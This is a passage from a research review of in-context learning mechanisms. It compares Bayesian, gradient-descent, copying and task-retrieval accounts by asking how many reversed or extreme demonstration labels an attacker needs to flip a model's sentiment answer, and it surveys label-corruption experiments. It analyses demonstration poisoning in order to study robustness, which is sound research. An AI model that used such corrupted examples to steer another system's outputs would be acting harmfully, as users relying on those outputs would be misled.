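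### Three outcomes for the film prompt

Suppose a model has learned sentiment classification but nothing like its reverse. Corrupted demonstrations can then only shift weight from one learned task to another. With all 16 labels reversed, sentiment classification is still the best match for the reviews, the layout and the label words, so the model answers "positive". It gives the same answer with all 160 labels reversed, and the prompt has no crossover point.

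If training did supply a reversed rule, the model can retrieve it, and the Bayesian log-odds apply as before. The model might also assemble the rule from parts. Todd and colleagues combined function vectors for simple list tasks, such as naming the capital of the first country and copying the last item, into one for naming the capital of the last country. This vector worked 60% of the time, compared with 32% for ten ordinary demonstrations. But a vector they built the same way for translating the last item into French worked only 6% of the time, compared with 45% for demonstrations. "Classify the sentiment" and "give the opposite" may therefore combine into a reversed rule in some models and not in others.

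A third outcome, in which the model retrieves the wrong task, needs the fewest examples. If a few lines pair film reviews with genres, the model may retrieve "name the genre" and answer "comedy". A familiar task can need very little evidence. In *Label Words as Local Task Vectors* (2024), a single demonstration raised accuracy on a knowledge task from 0 to 70%, whereas accuracy on a categorisation task passed 80% only after more than seven. Retrieving the wrong task makes the answer wrong but doesn't necessarily produce the one the attacker wants. Our measure L compares only "positive" with "negative", so it could miss this failure entirely.

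Experiments with false labels don't support the strictest version of the account. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found accuracy fairly insensitive to the number of correct labels, as pure retrieval predicts, but GPT-J was an exception. Halawi and colleagues found that on most datasets permuted labels did more harm as the number of demonstrations grew, which would not happen if the model had simply retrieved the ordinary task.

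### Retrieval with few examples, learning with many

Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, derive both behaviours from a single Bayesian calculation. They imagine a model trained on linear regression tasks that fall into groups. A task has a typical input, μ, and a rule, w, which turns an input x into the label w·x plus noise. The tasks in each group are scattered around the group's centre in a bell-shaped distribution, so the whole collection is a Gaussian mixture. The best possible prediction for a query is:

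prediction = x_query · Σ (weight of group × centre of group's rules)

Demonstrations change both quantities in the sum. They reweight the groups according to how well each one fits the inputs and labels, and they shift each group's centre toward the rule in the prompt. For one-dimensional inputs whose squares average 1, the shifted centre after k demonstrations is:

new centre = (old centre + kδ × rule shown) / (1 + kδ)

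Here δ is the variance of the rules within a group divided by the variance of the label noise. The demonstrations outweigh the old centre only when k exceeds 1/δ. Reweighting the groups is much faster if they are compact, because each early example multiplies the odds between two groups by some factor. The first few examples therefore select a group, which Lin and Lee call task retrieval. Moving the rule away from that group's centre, which they call task learning, takes many more examples.

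We can apply this to the film prompt with the same +1 and −1 coding as for gradient descent. Assume that training supplied one group of review-labelling tasks, centred on the correct rule, and that δ = 0.05. With *m* of *n* labels reversed, the centre moves from 1 to:

(1 + 0.05 × (*n* − 2*m*)) / (1 + 0.05*n*)

The answer flips when the reversed labels outnumber the correct ones by more than 1/δ, or 20. Sixteen reviews are too few for that. Even with all their labels reversed, the centre falls only to 0.11 and the answer stays just barely "positive". In the long prompt, the answer flips when 91 of the 160 labels are reversed. With no correctly labelled examples, 21 reversed labels are enough to flip it.

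As in the two-concept Bayesian calculation, the reversed labels need a fixed lead, but its size now depends on how varied the training tasks were. At δ = 0.01 the lead rises to 100, and the prediction for the long prompt flips only at 131. A model could therefore appear unaffected by reversed labels in a short prompt and still follow them in a longer one.

### Early ascent

If retrieval comes first, a model's error can rise over the first demonstrations and fall later, even when every demonstration is correct. Lin and Lee call this early ascent.

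In Lin and Lee's simplest example, tasks in group A have inputs around +1 and the rule −1, while tasks in group B have inputs around −1 and the rule +1. The demonstrations have inputs around +1 and the rule +1, so they resemble A in their inputs and B in their rule. Because labels are noisy in training, the inputs are a better clue to the group. By their measure of mismatch, each demonstration counts 2 against B because of its input and 1 against A because of its label. Each demonstration therefore multiplies the odds in favor of A, which has the wrong rule, by about 2.7.

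Retrieval dominated up to about 32 demonstrations, and the error fell only after that, as A's centre shifted toward the correct rule. The shift is slow here because δ is 0.000625. By Lin and Lee's formula, A's rule moves only from −1 to −0.92 after 32 demonstrations and takes about 800 to reach zero. Lin and Lee prove that early ascent must occur if the task groups are compact enough and the most misleading group predicts worse than the model does without demonstrations.

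Real models sometimes behave this way. GPT-3's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, was 76.2% with no demonstrations, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Xie and colleagues had attributed such dips to the prompt's unfamiliar layout, and these figures fit either explanation. Lin and Lee also gave GPT-3.5 a question about the colour of apples with its correct Korean translation, followed by the same question in English about bananas. GPT-3.5 retrieved question answering instead of translation and replied in Korean that bananas are yellow.

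An attacker could cause this kind of failure by choosing the inputs and leaving every label correct. But the damage should be greatest at an intermediate number of examples, since the model learns the rule once it has seen enough correct ones.

### How long false labels remain harmless

Lin and Lee also predict the reverse pattern for what they call biased labels, which follow a rule close to a familiar one but not identical to it. At first such labels help, because they are good enough to identify the familiar task. With more of them, the model starts to learn the false rule, and its error on the familiar task rises again. They call this bounded efficacy. In simplified form, their upper limit on the error after k demonstrations is:

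A × min(1, Bk²) + C·e^(−ck) + D·e^(−√k/8)

The last two terms shrink as the model identifies the familiar task. The first term grows as the model learns the false rule, up to a ceiling A set by the distance between the two rules. B is proportional to δ², so the compactness of the training groups again determines how long the false labels remain harmless.

Lin and Lee tested the prediction on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. They used addition problems with two-digit numbers, but replaced the plus sign with a question mark in brackets and made every answer in the demonstrations one too high.

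| Demonstrations | Ordinary sum | Sum plus one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0% |
| 1 | 63.8% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 66.1% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 50.7% | 39.5% |
| 8 | 20.7% | 75.6% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 83.2% |

Interpolating between four and eight demonstrations puts the crossover at about five. Anyone who had stopped at two would have concluded that false examples improve GPT-4's addition. Part of the initial improvement is an artifact of the test, because without demonstrations GPT-4 often replied that it didn't know what the question mark stood for. The later reversal doesn't have this problem. However, every demonstration was false, so the experiment varied only the number of false demonstrations, not their share.

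Random labels gave a similar result. Earlier tests with up to 32 demonstrations found that random labels did almost as well as true ones. Lin and Lee used longer prompts with GPT-4, Llama 2 (13B and 70B), Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8×7B, on five datasets covering paraphrase, textual inference, hate speech and the sentiment of poems. Error began to rise after far fewer demonstrations with random labels than with true ones, so prompt length alone cannot explain the rise.

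Random labels contain no rule to learn, though. A model that inferred the labels were arbitrary would also become less accurate, but it would learn nothing an attacker could use to choose its answer. The GPT-4 sums are better evidence of learning because GPT-4 adopted the specific false rule.

The theory covers linear rules, noiseless demonstrations and a predictor that makes the best possible use of its training. Lin and Lee trained a ten-layer transformer on such tasks, and it came close to this ideal, though less close with more groups or higher-dimensional inputs.

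### Which heads carry the task

Retrieval and copying both depend on attention heads, so researchers can test which kind of head matters more. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the top 2% of heads of each kind in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They scored induction heads on repeated random text and function-vector heads using Todd and colleagues' method. The two groups shared no heads in seven of the models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. The scores were still correlated, and in most models function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

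This correlation can mislead. When Yin and Steinhardt disabled induction heads without regard to their overlap with function-vector heads, accuracy after ten demonstrations fell more than when they disabled random heads. But when they spared the top function-vector heads, disabling induction heads in models with over a billion weights did about as little harm as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The gap between the two effects widened with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds of heads mattered about equally.

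Part of the conflict with Olsson and colleagues comes from how each group measured in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the improvement in prediction over the course of a text, and by that measure induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the models Yin and Steinhardt tested. Heads can also change roles during training. In Pythia, a family of open research models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction.

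The design of the comparison somewhat favours function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt chose function-vector heads for their effect on answers to demonstrated tasks, and induction heads for an attention pattern on random text. They tested the heads on different tasks from those used to choose them, which removes only some of the advantage. Many of the tasks also resemble naming a country's capital, where the answer isn't in the prompt and so can't be copied. Copying could matter more in the film prompt, where both possible answers appear eight times.

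Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, distinguish heads that promote the whole set of labels over other words from heads that promote the correct label over its rivals. This division fits the case of reversed labels better. Reversing labels leaves the label set unchanged, so most of the harm should come through the heads that choose between labels. In Llama-3-8B, the top 10% of induction heads ranked on average in about the top 20% for promoting the label set, but only in the top 50% for choosing within it. This need not conflict with Halawi and colleagues' finding that links copying heads to false labels, because they did not select those heads by the standard induction test on random text.

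### What a single vector cannot hold

A task vector is a summary, and summaries lose information. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector acts like one demonstration formed by a weighted average of the originals. If so, it should fail on tasks that no single example can convey. They tested rules that run in both directions, such as changing lower-case letters to capitals and capitals to lower case in the same prompt. Llama-7B's accuracy after ten demonstrations, or with only the task vector from them, was as follows:

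| Task | Demonstrations | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Lower case to capitals | 100% | 91% |
| Capitals to lower case | 100% | 99% |
| Both directions | 100% | 55% |
| English and French, both directions | 54% | 35% |
| Verbs and their "-ing" forms, both directions | 80% | 41% |
| Antonyms | 83% | 73% |

On the two-way letter task, the model with the vector could produce the right letter but chose between capitals and lower case almost at random. Demonstrations therefore give a model information that this vector doesn't contain, so an attacker's examples may also influence the answer without passing through the vector.

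Dong and colleagues' explanation is less secure than the result. They show that in a simplified linear model, one demonstration can produce only a rank-one rule, which cannot swap two items unless they are identical or exact opposites. But a rank-one rule turns every input into a multiple of the same output. Taken literally, it also couldn't turn 26 letters into 26 different capitals, yet the task vector did that 91% of the time. The rest of the network must therefore supply much of the rule, as in the retrieval account. The argument also doesn't rule out reversed sentiment, because "positive" and "negative" can lie at opposite ends of one direction.

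Other studies find that the summary is more scattered than the early experiments suggested. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that effective vectors tend to appear only at key tokens, such as the colon before an answer, and cover only part of a task made up of independent subtasks. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on regression from scratch. Task vectors emerged and brought the average squared error down to 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random guesses, but only with certain prompt formats. In deeper models, information about the task seemed to spread across layers. For tasks that involve images and questions, *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) replaces the demonstrations with two learned vectors instead of one.

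The vector may also depend on how the examples are presented. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) looked for heads that represent a concept the same way regardless of the question's format. The top 20 such heads had almost no overlap with the top 20 function-vector heads. Todd and colleagues had found that their vectors still worked in 20 other layouts. Across those layouts, the vectors raised GPT-J's accuracy on shuffled prompts from 32% to 76%, but the results varied widely.

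### Task vectors under partly false demonstrations

To predict a crossover point from task vectors, we would need to know how the vector moves as the share of reversed labels rises. The transplant experiments don't show this, because their prompts were either entirely correct or entirely shuffled. *From Compression to Expression* (2025) tracked the vector as the number of demonstrations grew. The vector's average position moved away from its position without demonstrations and toward a stable one for the task, and the vector varied less from prompt to prompt. Adding examples that are all false might likewise move it steadily toward the position for a reversed rule, if the model has one.

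Dong and colleagues altered one demonstration at a time and measured how far the vector moved. Later demonstrations moved it more than earlier ones. Whether the number or the share of false labels matters could therefore depend on where they are placed. If the vector is an average in which each demonstration counts 10% less than the one after it, the last 5 of 16 reviews outweigh the rest, as do the last 7 of 160. An attacker who controls the end of the prompt would need to falsify almost the same number of labels at either length, while false labels scattered at random would still have to make up about half of the total.

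## The four predictions compared on one prompt

With 16 film reviews and randomly reversed labels, three of the four accounts can predict a crossover at nearly the same point, nine or ten reversed labels. Finding a crossover there therefore reveals little about the mechanism. The accounts' predictions differ more when the prompt is longer, when one example is unusual, or when nothing in the prompt counteracts the attack.

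The table uses the illustrative values from the earlier derivations, such as prior odds of 99 to 1 and 10% label noise for the Bayesian account. An asterisk marks a cell where the account makes no definite prediction until we add an assumption.

| | Bayesian inference | Gradient descent | Copying | Task retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed labels needed among 16 | 10 | 9 | About 9, or 16 if the label words' meaning resists* | No number is enough if the model knows no reversed rule* |
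| Reversed labels needed among 160 | 82 | 81, or 9 with a fixed step size* | About 81, or 152 if the label words' meaning resists* | No number, or 91 if the model can also learn the rule* |
| Reversed labels needed with no correct ones | 3 | 1, or 9 with a fixed step size* | A few, or no number if the words' meaning outweighs copying* | No number, or 21 if the model can also learn the rule* |
| One extreme example | Limited or unlimited effect, depending on the noise the model expects* | Can move the answer anywhere | Can take over the vote, but no more | Can change which known task the model performs |
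| Similarity to the query | No effect | Influence grows in proportion | Influence grows exponentially with the match | No effect |
| Order of the examples | No effect | No effect, unless the model processes examples one at a time* | No effect, unless heads favour some positions* | No effect, unless the task vector favours some positions* |
| Spread to tasks not shown | Yes, if one concept covers both tasks* | As far as the inputs resemble each other | Little, unless heads retrieve a rule* | Yes, if the retrieved task is broad enough* |
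| Longer honest context | Each correct label cancels a reversed one | Dilutes the false labels, or has no effect with a fixed step size* | Dilutes ordinary false labels, but a near-duplicate much less | Little effect once the model has identified the task |

The row on spread covers queries unlike the demonstrations, such as a request to sort news by topic after a list of film reviews with reversed labels. On the Bayesian account, the model should reverse the topics too if it infers the concept "labels are reversed", but should reverse only film review labels if it infers "film reviews have reversed labels". The account does not specify how broad a concept is. On the gradient descent account, the false rule should carry over to restaurant reviews, which resemble film reviews, but much less to news.

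### Ridge regression and the similarity vote

Some of these differences disappear when we write the procedures as equations. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied a case where Bayesian inference and a standard regression method coincide exactly. Each label is w·x plus noise from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with variance σ², and each weight in w has a standard normal prior. A Bayesian model then finds the most probable rule by minimising:

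Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + σ²|w|²

This is ridge regression, and gradient descent on the same sum converges to the same rule. *Continuum Transformers Perform In-Context Learning by Operator Gradient Descent* (2025) likewise states that, for one transformer construction, gradient descent approaches the best possible Bayesian prediction as the number of layers grows without limit.

The two methods therefore share a weakness. Take 16 inputs that all equal 1, and centre the prior on the correct rule, +1, instead of on zero. The prediction becomes:

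(σ² + Σ yᵢ) / (σ² + 16)

The prior acts like σ² extra correct labels. If σ² is 4 and the other 15 labels are +1, a single false label below −19 makes the prediction negative, and lowering that label further lowers the prediction without limit. Lin and Lee's formula for task learning has the same form, and in it the familiar rule counts as 1/δ correct demonstrations.

A Bayesian model limited to a finite list of rules is harder to push outside that list. Raventós and colleagues show that it predicts with an average of those rules, weighted by how well each fits the demonstrations. Suppose its only rules are +1 and −1, with equal prior probability and an assumed noise variance of 1. A label *y* then adds −2*y* to the log-odds of the false rule, −1. One label of −31 adds 62, which outweighs the 30 that 15 correct labels subtract. The prediction still cannot fall below −1, so the attacker can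 choose between the model's rules but cannot obtain an arbitrary number.

Copying has its own statistical counterpart. Kernel regression predicts a weighted average of the labels, using a similarity function K called a kernel:

prediction = Σ yᵢ K(x_query, xᵢ) / Σ K(x_query, xᵢ)

With an exponential kernel, this is the softmax vote, as *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) notes. One step of gradient descent also adds up labels multiplied by similarities, but it divides by the number of examples instead of the total similarity. An extreme input therefore has unlimited influence on the gradient descent prediction, but not on the vote. *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context* (2023) connects the two methods by proving that a transformer's layers can carry out gradient descent using a kernel as the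 measure of similarity.

*Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression* (2023) links this vote to Bayesian inference. Under assumptions borrowed from Xie and colleagues, Han, Wang and colleagues prove that Bayesian predictions approach kernel regression as demonstrations accumulate, apart from a remaining error that depends on how much the task differs from the training text as a whole. The approximation may therefore be poor for an attacker's unfamiliar rule.

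Han and colleagues also tried to reconstruct GPT-J's answers on film reviews by averaging the demonstrated labels, weighted by a single head's attention. Reconstructions from the best heads matched the model's answer up to 89.2% of the time and the correct answer 86.4% of the time. GPT-J itself was 89.6% accurate, so two methods this accurate would agree about 79% of the time even if their errors were unrelated. The observed agreement is higher, but some of the excess could come from reviews that are difficult for any method. Han and colleagues acknowledge that kernel regression cannot explain why the order of demonstrations matters or why models are often robust to random labels.

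### When one example has limited influence

Ridge regression is vulnerable to one extreme label because it assumes normal noise, under which very large errors are almost impossible. Under that assumption, a Bayesian model's rule will change drastically to reduce the error on that label. Student's t distribution has heavier tails, so large errors are much more likely. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (Gagnon, 2025) compared the two assumptions on 20 data points while steadily raising one label. The fitted slope followed the outlier under normal noise but not under Student's t.

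We can see why by returning to the choice between the rules +1 and −1. The next table gives the log-odds that one label adds to the false rule, with a noise scale of 1 and, for Student's t, four degrees of freedom (a setting that controls how heavy the tails are):

| False label | Normal noise | Student's t noise |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| −2.2 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| −31 | 62 | 0.3 |

Under Student's t, no label can add more than 2.4. A label of −31 adds almost nothing because it is almost equally unlikely under both rules. If the rules are initially equally likely, an attacker who chooses the most effective labels needs 7 of 16 labels, or 67 of 160. Changing only the assumed noise raises the minimum from one example to about 42% of the prompt, although both models apply Bayes' rule exactly.

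*Theoretical properties of Bayesian Student-t linear regression* (2022) shows that the protection is incomplete because the model rejects outliers only partially, leaving a trace of their influence. Gagnon's theorem also holds the inputs fixed while the labels become extreme. The more extreme an input is, the more extreme its label must be before the model discounts it, so an attacker who can alter inputs may keep some influence. Robustness also makes estimates less precise on clean data and requires more computation.

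Gradient descent can also limit influence if it minimises a different loss. *High-dimensional robust regression under heavy-tailed data* (2023) describes the statistician Peter Huber's solution, which trims the squared loss so that large errors count for less. But training a transformer on ordinary data doesn't particularly favour learning such a loss. Anwar and colleagues point out that even hand-designed methods for robust linear regression have improved significantly only in the last decade.

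Trained transformers may nevertheless cope with accidental errors. In *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024), a transformer was steadier than the baseline models when a few labels were outliers, especially when the outliers were large. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026) reports that transformers trained with 30% of labels randomly flipped used the same basic procedure as those trained without noise. That procedure resembles mean shift, which repeatedly moves points toward the average of similar points. But random errors are a mild test because, unlike the attacks of Anwar and colleagues, they aren't chosen to exploit the procedure.

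Architecture also matters. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?*, compared a one-layer linear transformer with a one-layer version of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. Mamba adds a gate that can scale down an example's contribution. The linear transformer works reliably only if fewer than half the examples are corrupted, whereas the gated model can tolerate a share close to 100%. Its guarantee covers a corrupted share below:

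min(1, share corrupted in training × training length / test length)

For a model trained on 40-example prompts with 40% corrupted, the guarantee covers prompts with fewer than 16 corrupted examples. That is almost any share of a 16-example prompt but less than 10% of a 160-example one, so for long prompts the guarantee depends on the number of corrupted examples rather than their share. The guarantee also requires corrupted inputs to contain an extra pattern related to those seen in training. An ordinary review with a reversed label has no such pattern, so the gate would have nothing to detect.

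Manipulability therefore depends less on which account is correct than on whether one example's influence is bounded and how strongly the other examples and the model's prior counteract it. The same Bayesian calculation can give the wrong answer after one false label or still give the right answer after six, depending on how much label noise it assumes. Even bounded influence offers little protection if the attacker supplies every example, because only the model's prior then counteracts them.

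### One model can switch strategies

A single model may not follow one account all the time. Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on different numbers of regression tasks and then tested them on unfamiliar ones. With few training tasks, the models predicted with a weighted average of the rules from training. Further training brought them closer to this averaging until the number of tasks passed a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, above which it brought them closer to ridge regression, which can learn any linear rule. An attacker could therefore get answers from one model that a similar model with less varied training would never give.

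*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana et al., 2024) identified four strategies that two-layer transformers used to continue sequences from a set of Markov chains, each of which fixes how likely every symbol is to follow every other. A model could either retrieve a chain it knew or estimate a new one from the context, and in either case it could use the frequencies of single symbols or of adjacent pairs. A weighted mixture of the four reproduced the models' predictions almost perfectly.

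The weights changed during training. With 64 chains, the model first relied on single-symbol frequencies, then estimated new chains from symbol pairs, and after about 1,000 steps began reverting to chains it had learned in training. In another model, trained on 128 chains, the error on familiar sequences changed smoothly while the dominant strategy switched, so the change was hard to see in the training curve. A model four times as wide needed 16 times as many training chains before it estimated new ones from symbol pairs. Park and colleagues also found that changing the context length can change which strategy dominates, sometimes abruptly.

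Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned this competition into a formula. They treat a model's prediction as a weighted average of a memorising strategy, which considers only tasks from training, and a generalising strategy, which considers every task of the same kind. The log-odds between the two are:

γN^(1−α) × (advantage in training error) − (penalty for extra complexity)

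Here N is the number of training steps. Memorising is more complex but gives lower error on the training tasks, so its weight grows as training continues. Bigelow and colleagues applied the power law to evidence from demonstrations, where N is the number of examples in the prompt.

With only three fitted constants, Wurgaft and colleagues explained 97% of the variation in the models' predictions on regression tasks and matched 92% of the predictions on a classification task. The data and models were simple, however, and the fits cover familiar kinds of sequences, not corrupted ones. Unlike Raventós and colleagues, they found that models trained on a task about drawing coloured balls from urns kept moving slowly toward memorisation even when training was highly varied. The threshold may therefore mark where the switch to memorisation becomes very slow instead of where it stops.

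A mixture of strategies could change the result for the film prompt. Suppose the memorising strategy always answers "positive", while the other answers "negative" with a probability equal to the share of reversed labels. If memorising has a weight of 30%, the crossover comes when 12 of 16 labels, or 115 of 160, are reversed. If more training raises that weight to 60%, the probability of "negative" never exceeds 40%, so no number of reversed labels flips the answer. A crossover point measured on one model may therefore not apply to a wider model, a later stage of training or a longer prompt. A language model may also have memorised some tasks and generalised on others, so its results on film reviews might not carry over to another task.

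### Observations that would separate the accounts

Since several accounts can produce the same crossover point, the most useful experiments change one feature of the prompt and measure how L responds:

- **Prompt length.** If the crossover stays near nine reversed labels at every length, the model probably uses a fixed step size. Bayesian evidence predicts a required share that falls toward 50%. A constant share well above half suggests resistance from the label words or a mixture of strategies. Experimenters need several lengths, because a longer context may also change the strategy.
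- **Similarity to the query.** Moving one false label from a random review to a near-duplicate of the query should have a large effect only if the model copies by similarity. Gradient descent predicts a smaller effect, and a Bayesian or retrieval model should hardly respond.
- **False labels on the opposite class.** Relabelling a hostile review "positive" should lower L slightly under direct copying, but raise it under gradient descent or if the model infers a reversed rule.
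- **One increasingly extreme example.** Its influence should keep growing under squared error, level off under softmax attention, and rise and then fall if the model expects heavy-tailed noise.
- **Order.** Shuffling whole demonstrations should change nothing if the model simply adds up their contributions. A consistent advantage for late examples would point to example-by-example learning or a preference for certain positions, both of which require additions to the basic accounts.
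- **A task absent from the prompt.** If reversed film reviews also reverse the labels on news topics, the model has probably inferred or retrieved something broader than a rule about films. Neither similarity between inputs nor direct copying would readily explain this.
- **The first few false labels.** If false labels first improve accuracy and then reduce it as more arrive, the model has probably retrieved a familiar task before learning the false rule. A simple vote should not produce this reversal.

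## Tests with false labels

The simplest way to test the four accounts is to falsify a growing share of the demonstration labels and measure how the model's answers change. Experimenters usually grade those answers against the true labels, so on a task with two labels, a model that follows the reversed rule scores well below 50%. The results seemed contradictory for several years, largely because researchers used different kinds of false labels, different numbers of demonstrations and models of very different sizes.

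### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues gave 16 demonstrations to models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, drawing each label at random from the possible ones. Across 26 datasets, random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences usually lowered scores more, by 3 to 16 points. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the available labels, the kind of text and the format.

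If a task has two possible labels, about half of randomly assigned labels are correct, so our short film prompt would contain about eight false ones. None of the accounts predicts a reversal at eight, but the number varies. Ten or more labels would be false in 23% of prompts, and 12 or more in 4%. With our illustrative values, the Bayesian account puts the crossover at ten, so it predicts a wrong answer in 23% of prompts. A plain vote that ignores the model's prior would do no better than guessing. A loss of two or three points suggests a crossover at 12 or 13, which means that the model's existing knowledge of the task strongly influences its answers. This estimate is rough because some of the datasets have more than two labels.

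Min and colleagues also varied the share of wrong labels on nine datasets, and performance changed little in most cases. With every label wrong, GPT-J kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations on multiple-choice questions. On classification it lost nearly 10 points, but still did better than with no demonstrations.

### Evidence that labels matter

Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, repeated the experiment with GPT-J and GPT-NeoX on 17 classification datasets and fitted a straight line to the results. Accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for each percentage point drop in correct labels, so falsifying all of them would lower it by about 30 points. The slope varied by dataset, from slightly below zero to 0.8 on a hate-speech dataset. Where it was below 0.1, the models had barely beaten guessing even with correct labels, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

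Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers determine a model's answer. The usual method compares the probability of each label after the review. For their classification curve, Min and colleagues used the "channel" method, which compares the probability of the review after each label. Yoo and colleagues found that this method makes a model less sensitive to false labels.

The straight line explained 81% to 86% of the variation, but this does not show that the decline was gradual. Suppose accuracy stayed at 100% until half the labels were false, was 50% at that point, and then dropped to zero. A straight line fitted to measurements at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% false labels would still explain 90% of the variation.

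In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) measured probabilities as well as accuracy. They tested models with up to 70 billion weights on nine datasets, using every number of demonstrations that fitted in the context window. When a model could do the task at all, random labels almost always lowered the probability it assigned to the correct answer. For Llama-2-70B on the film-review dataset SST-2, random labels reduced a typical probability by a factor of about 1.7. Such a change affects accuracy only if L crosses zero.

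Kossen and colleagues also asked the models to identify which of two researchers on the team had written each of a set of private messages. Llama-2 learned to do so, although the messages could not have been in its training data. Pure retrieval can explain this only if the retrieved task is as broad as "tell two writers apart", and even then the model would have to learn from the labels which writer is which.

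Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tried to separate recognising a known task from learning a new rule. They compared correct labels, random labels and arbitrary symbols assigned consistently to the classes. On 16 datasets, larger models and more demonstrations, up to 32, hardly changed accuracy with random labels but raised it with arbitrary symbols. After 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 model and OPT-66B did as well with symbols as with correct labels.

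Pan and colleagues treat accuracy with random labels as a measure of recognition alone. But a model that learns from labels will also learn from random ones, which lowers its accuracy. The accuracy curve could therefore stay flat even while recognition improves, if growing interference from the random labels cancels the gain.

### Consistently reversed labels

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment closest to our film prompt. The researchers randomly reversed a growing share of the labels in prompts with 32 demonstrations, on up to six two-label datasets. With all labels reversed, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it gave the reversed answer 77.5% of the time. Smaller models' accuracy stayed fairly flat and often did not fall below 50%.

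Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override the labels' usual meaning emerges with scale. Training also matters, since even the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3's accuracy against the true labels fell only to about 50% when all labels were reversed. Accuracy fell to 31% for Google's PaLM, but versions of PaLM trained to follow instructions did not fall below chance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that models followed reversed labels again after further training on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels, although that training included no reversed labels. Developers can therefore change this form of manipulability without changing a model's size.

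Kossen and colleagues found that models often learned reversed labels well enough to beat guessing, but remained less certain than with correct labels. This gap had stopped closing by the time the context was full. The copying account predicts a lasting gap, while the simple Bayesian account predicts that enough evidence should close it. However, context windows in 2023 were short, and slow improvement can look like a plateau over a short context.

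Longer context windows allowed a better test in 2024, when Agarwal and colleagues studied prompts with hundreds of demonstrations, including some with permuted labels. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, cites the study as evidence that many demonstrations can overcome biases, while Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, stresses that smaller models struggled even with hundreds of them. Both could be right if smaller models need more examples. Bigelow and colleagues reused this design in their financial-news test, which also took many demonstrations.

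### Why the early results seemed to conflict

The original experiment combined several choices that make false labels look harmless:

| | Makes the effect look small | Makes the effect visible |
|---|---|---|
| False labels | Random | Consistently reversed |
| Demonstrations | 16 or fewer | Dozens or hundreds |
| Model | Mostly under 20 billion weights | Larger, without instruction training |
| Measure | Whether the top answer is right | The probability of each answer |

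Some later experiments changed one of these choices at a time. Halawi and colleagues found that permuted labels did nearly twice as much harm in GPT-J as the same number of random labels. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) kept the kind of error the same and varied the number of demonstrations, which contained worked reasoning with mistakes. Four or five demonstrations made almost no difference, but 40 cut accuracy by about half on date calculations and school mathematics. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on a coin-flip task, where only a few answers are possible.

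Lin and Lee found that GPT-4 took between four and eight false sums to change its rule, so a test with few demonstrations can make a model seem harder to manipulate than it is.

### Newer models

Krishna Kumar tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on up to eight demonstrations with reversed labels, and concluded that small models cannot flip their labels. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. This rate counts answers that match both the true label and its reversal. No answer can match both, so the rate would have been zero for any model.

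With eight correct demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled 92.5% of SST-2 reviews correctly. With eight reversed demonstrations, its accuracy fell to 47.4%, so 52.6% of its answers matched the reversed labels. A single reversed demonstration had lowered accuracy by only 5 to 10 percentage points on sentiment tasks. When every demonstration is reversed, it therefore takes about eight, on average, for the model's answers to match the false labels as often as the true ones. The model could have reached 47.4% by flipping its answer on about half the reviews or by giving every review the same label.

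Eight is more than the three our Bayesian example predicts. We can make the example predict eight by raising the expected share of wrong labels from 10% to about 36%, or by lowering the prior, so we can learn little about the mechanism from this one number.

A better design keeps the share of false labels fixed while adding demonstrations. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) did this with seven models of about a billion weights, including Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and several that are not pure transformers, using 4 to 32 demonstrations from 16 classification datasets. Adding demonstrations helped most models when 75% of the labels were correct, but hurt when 25% or none were.

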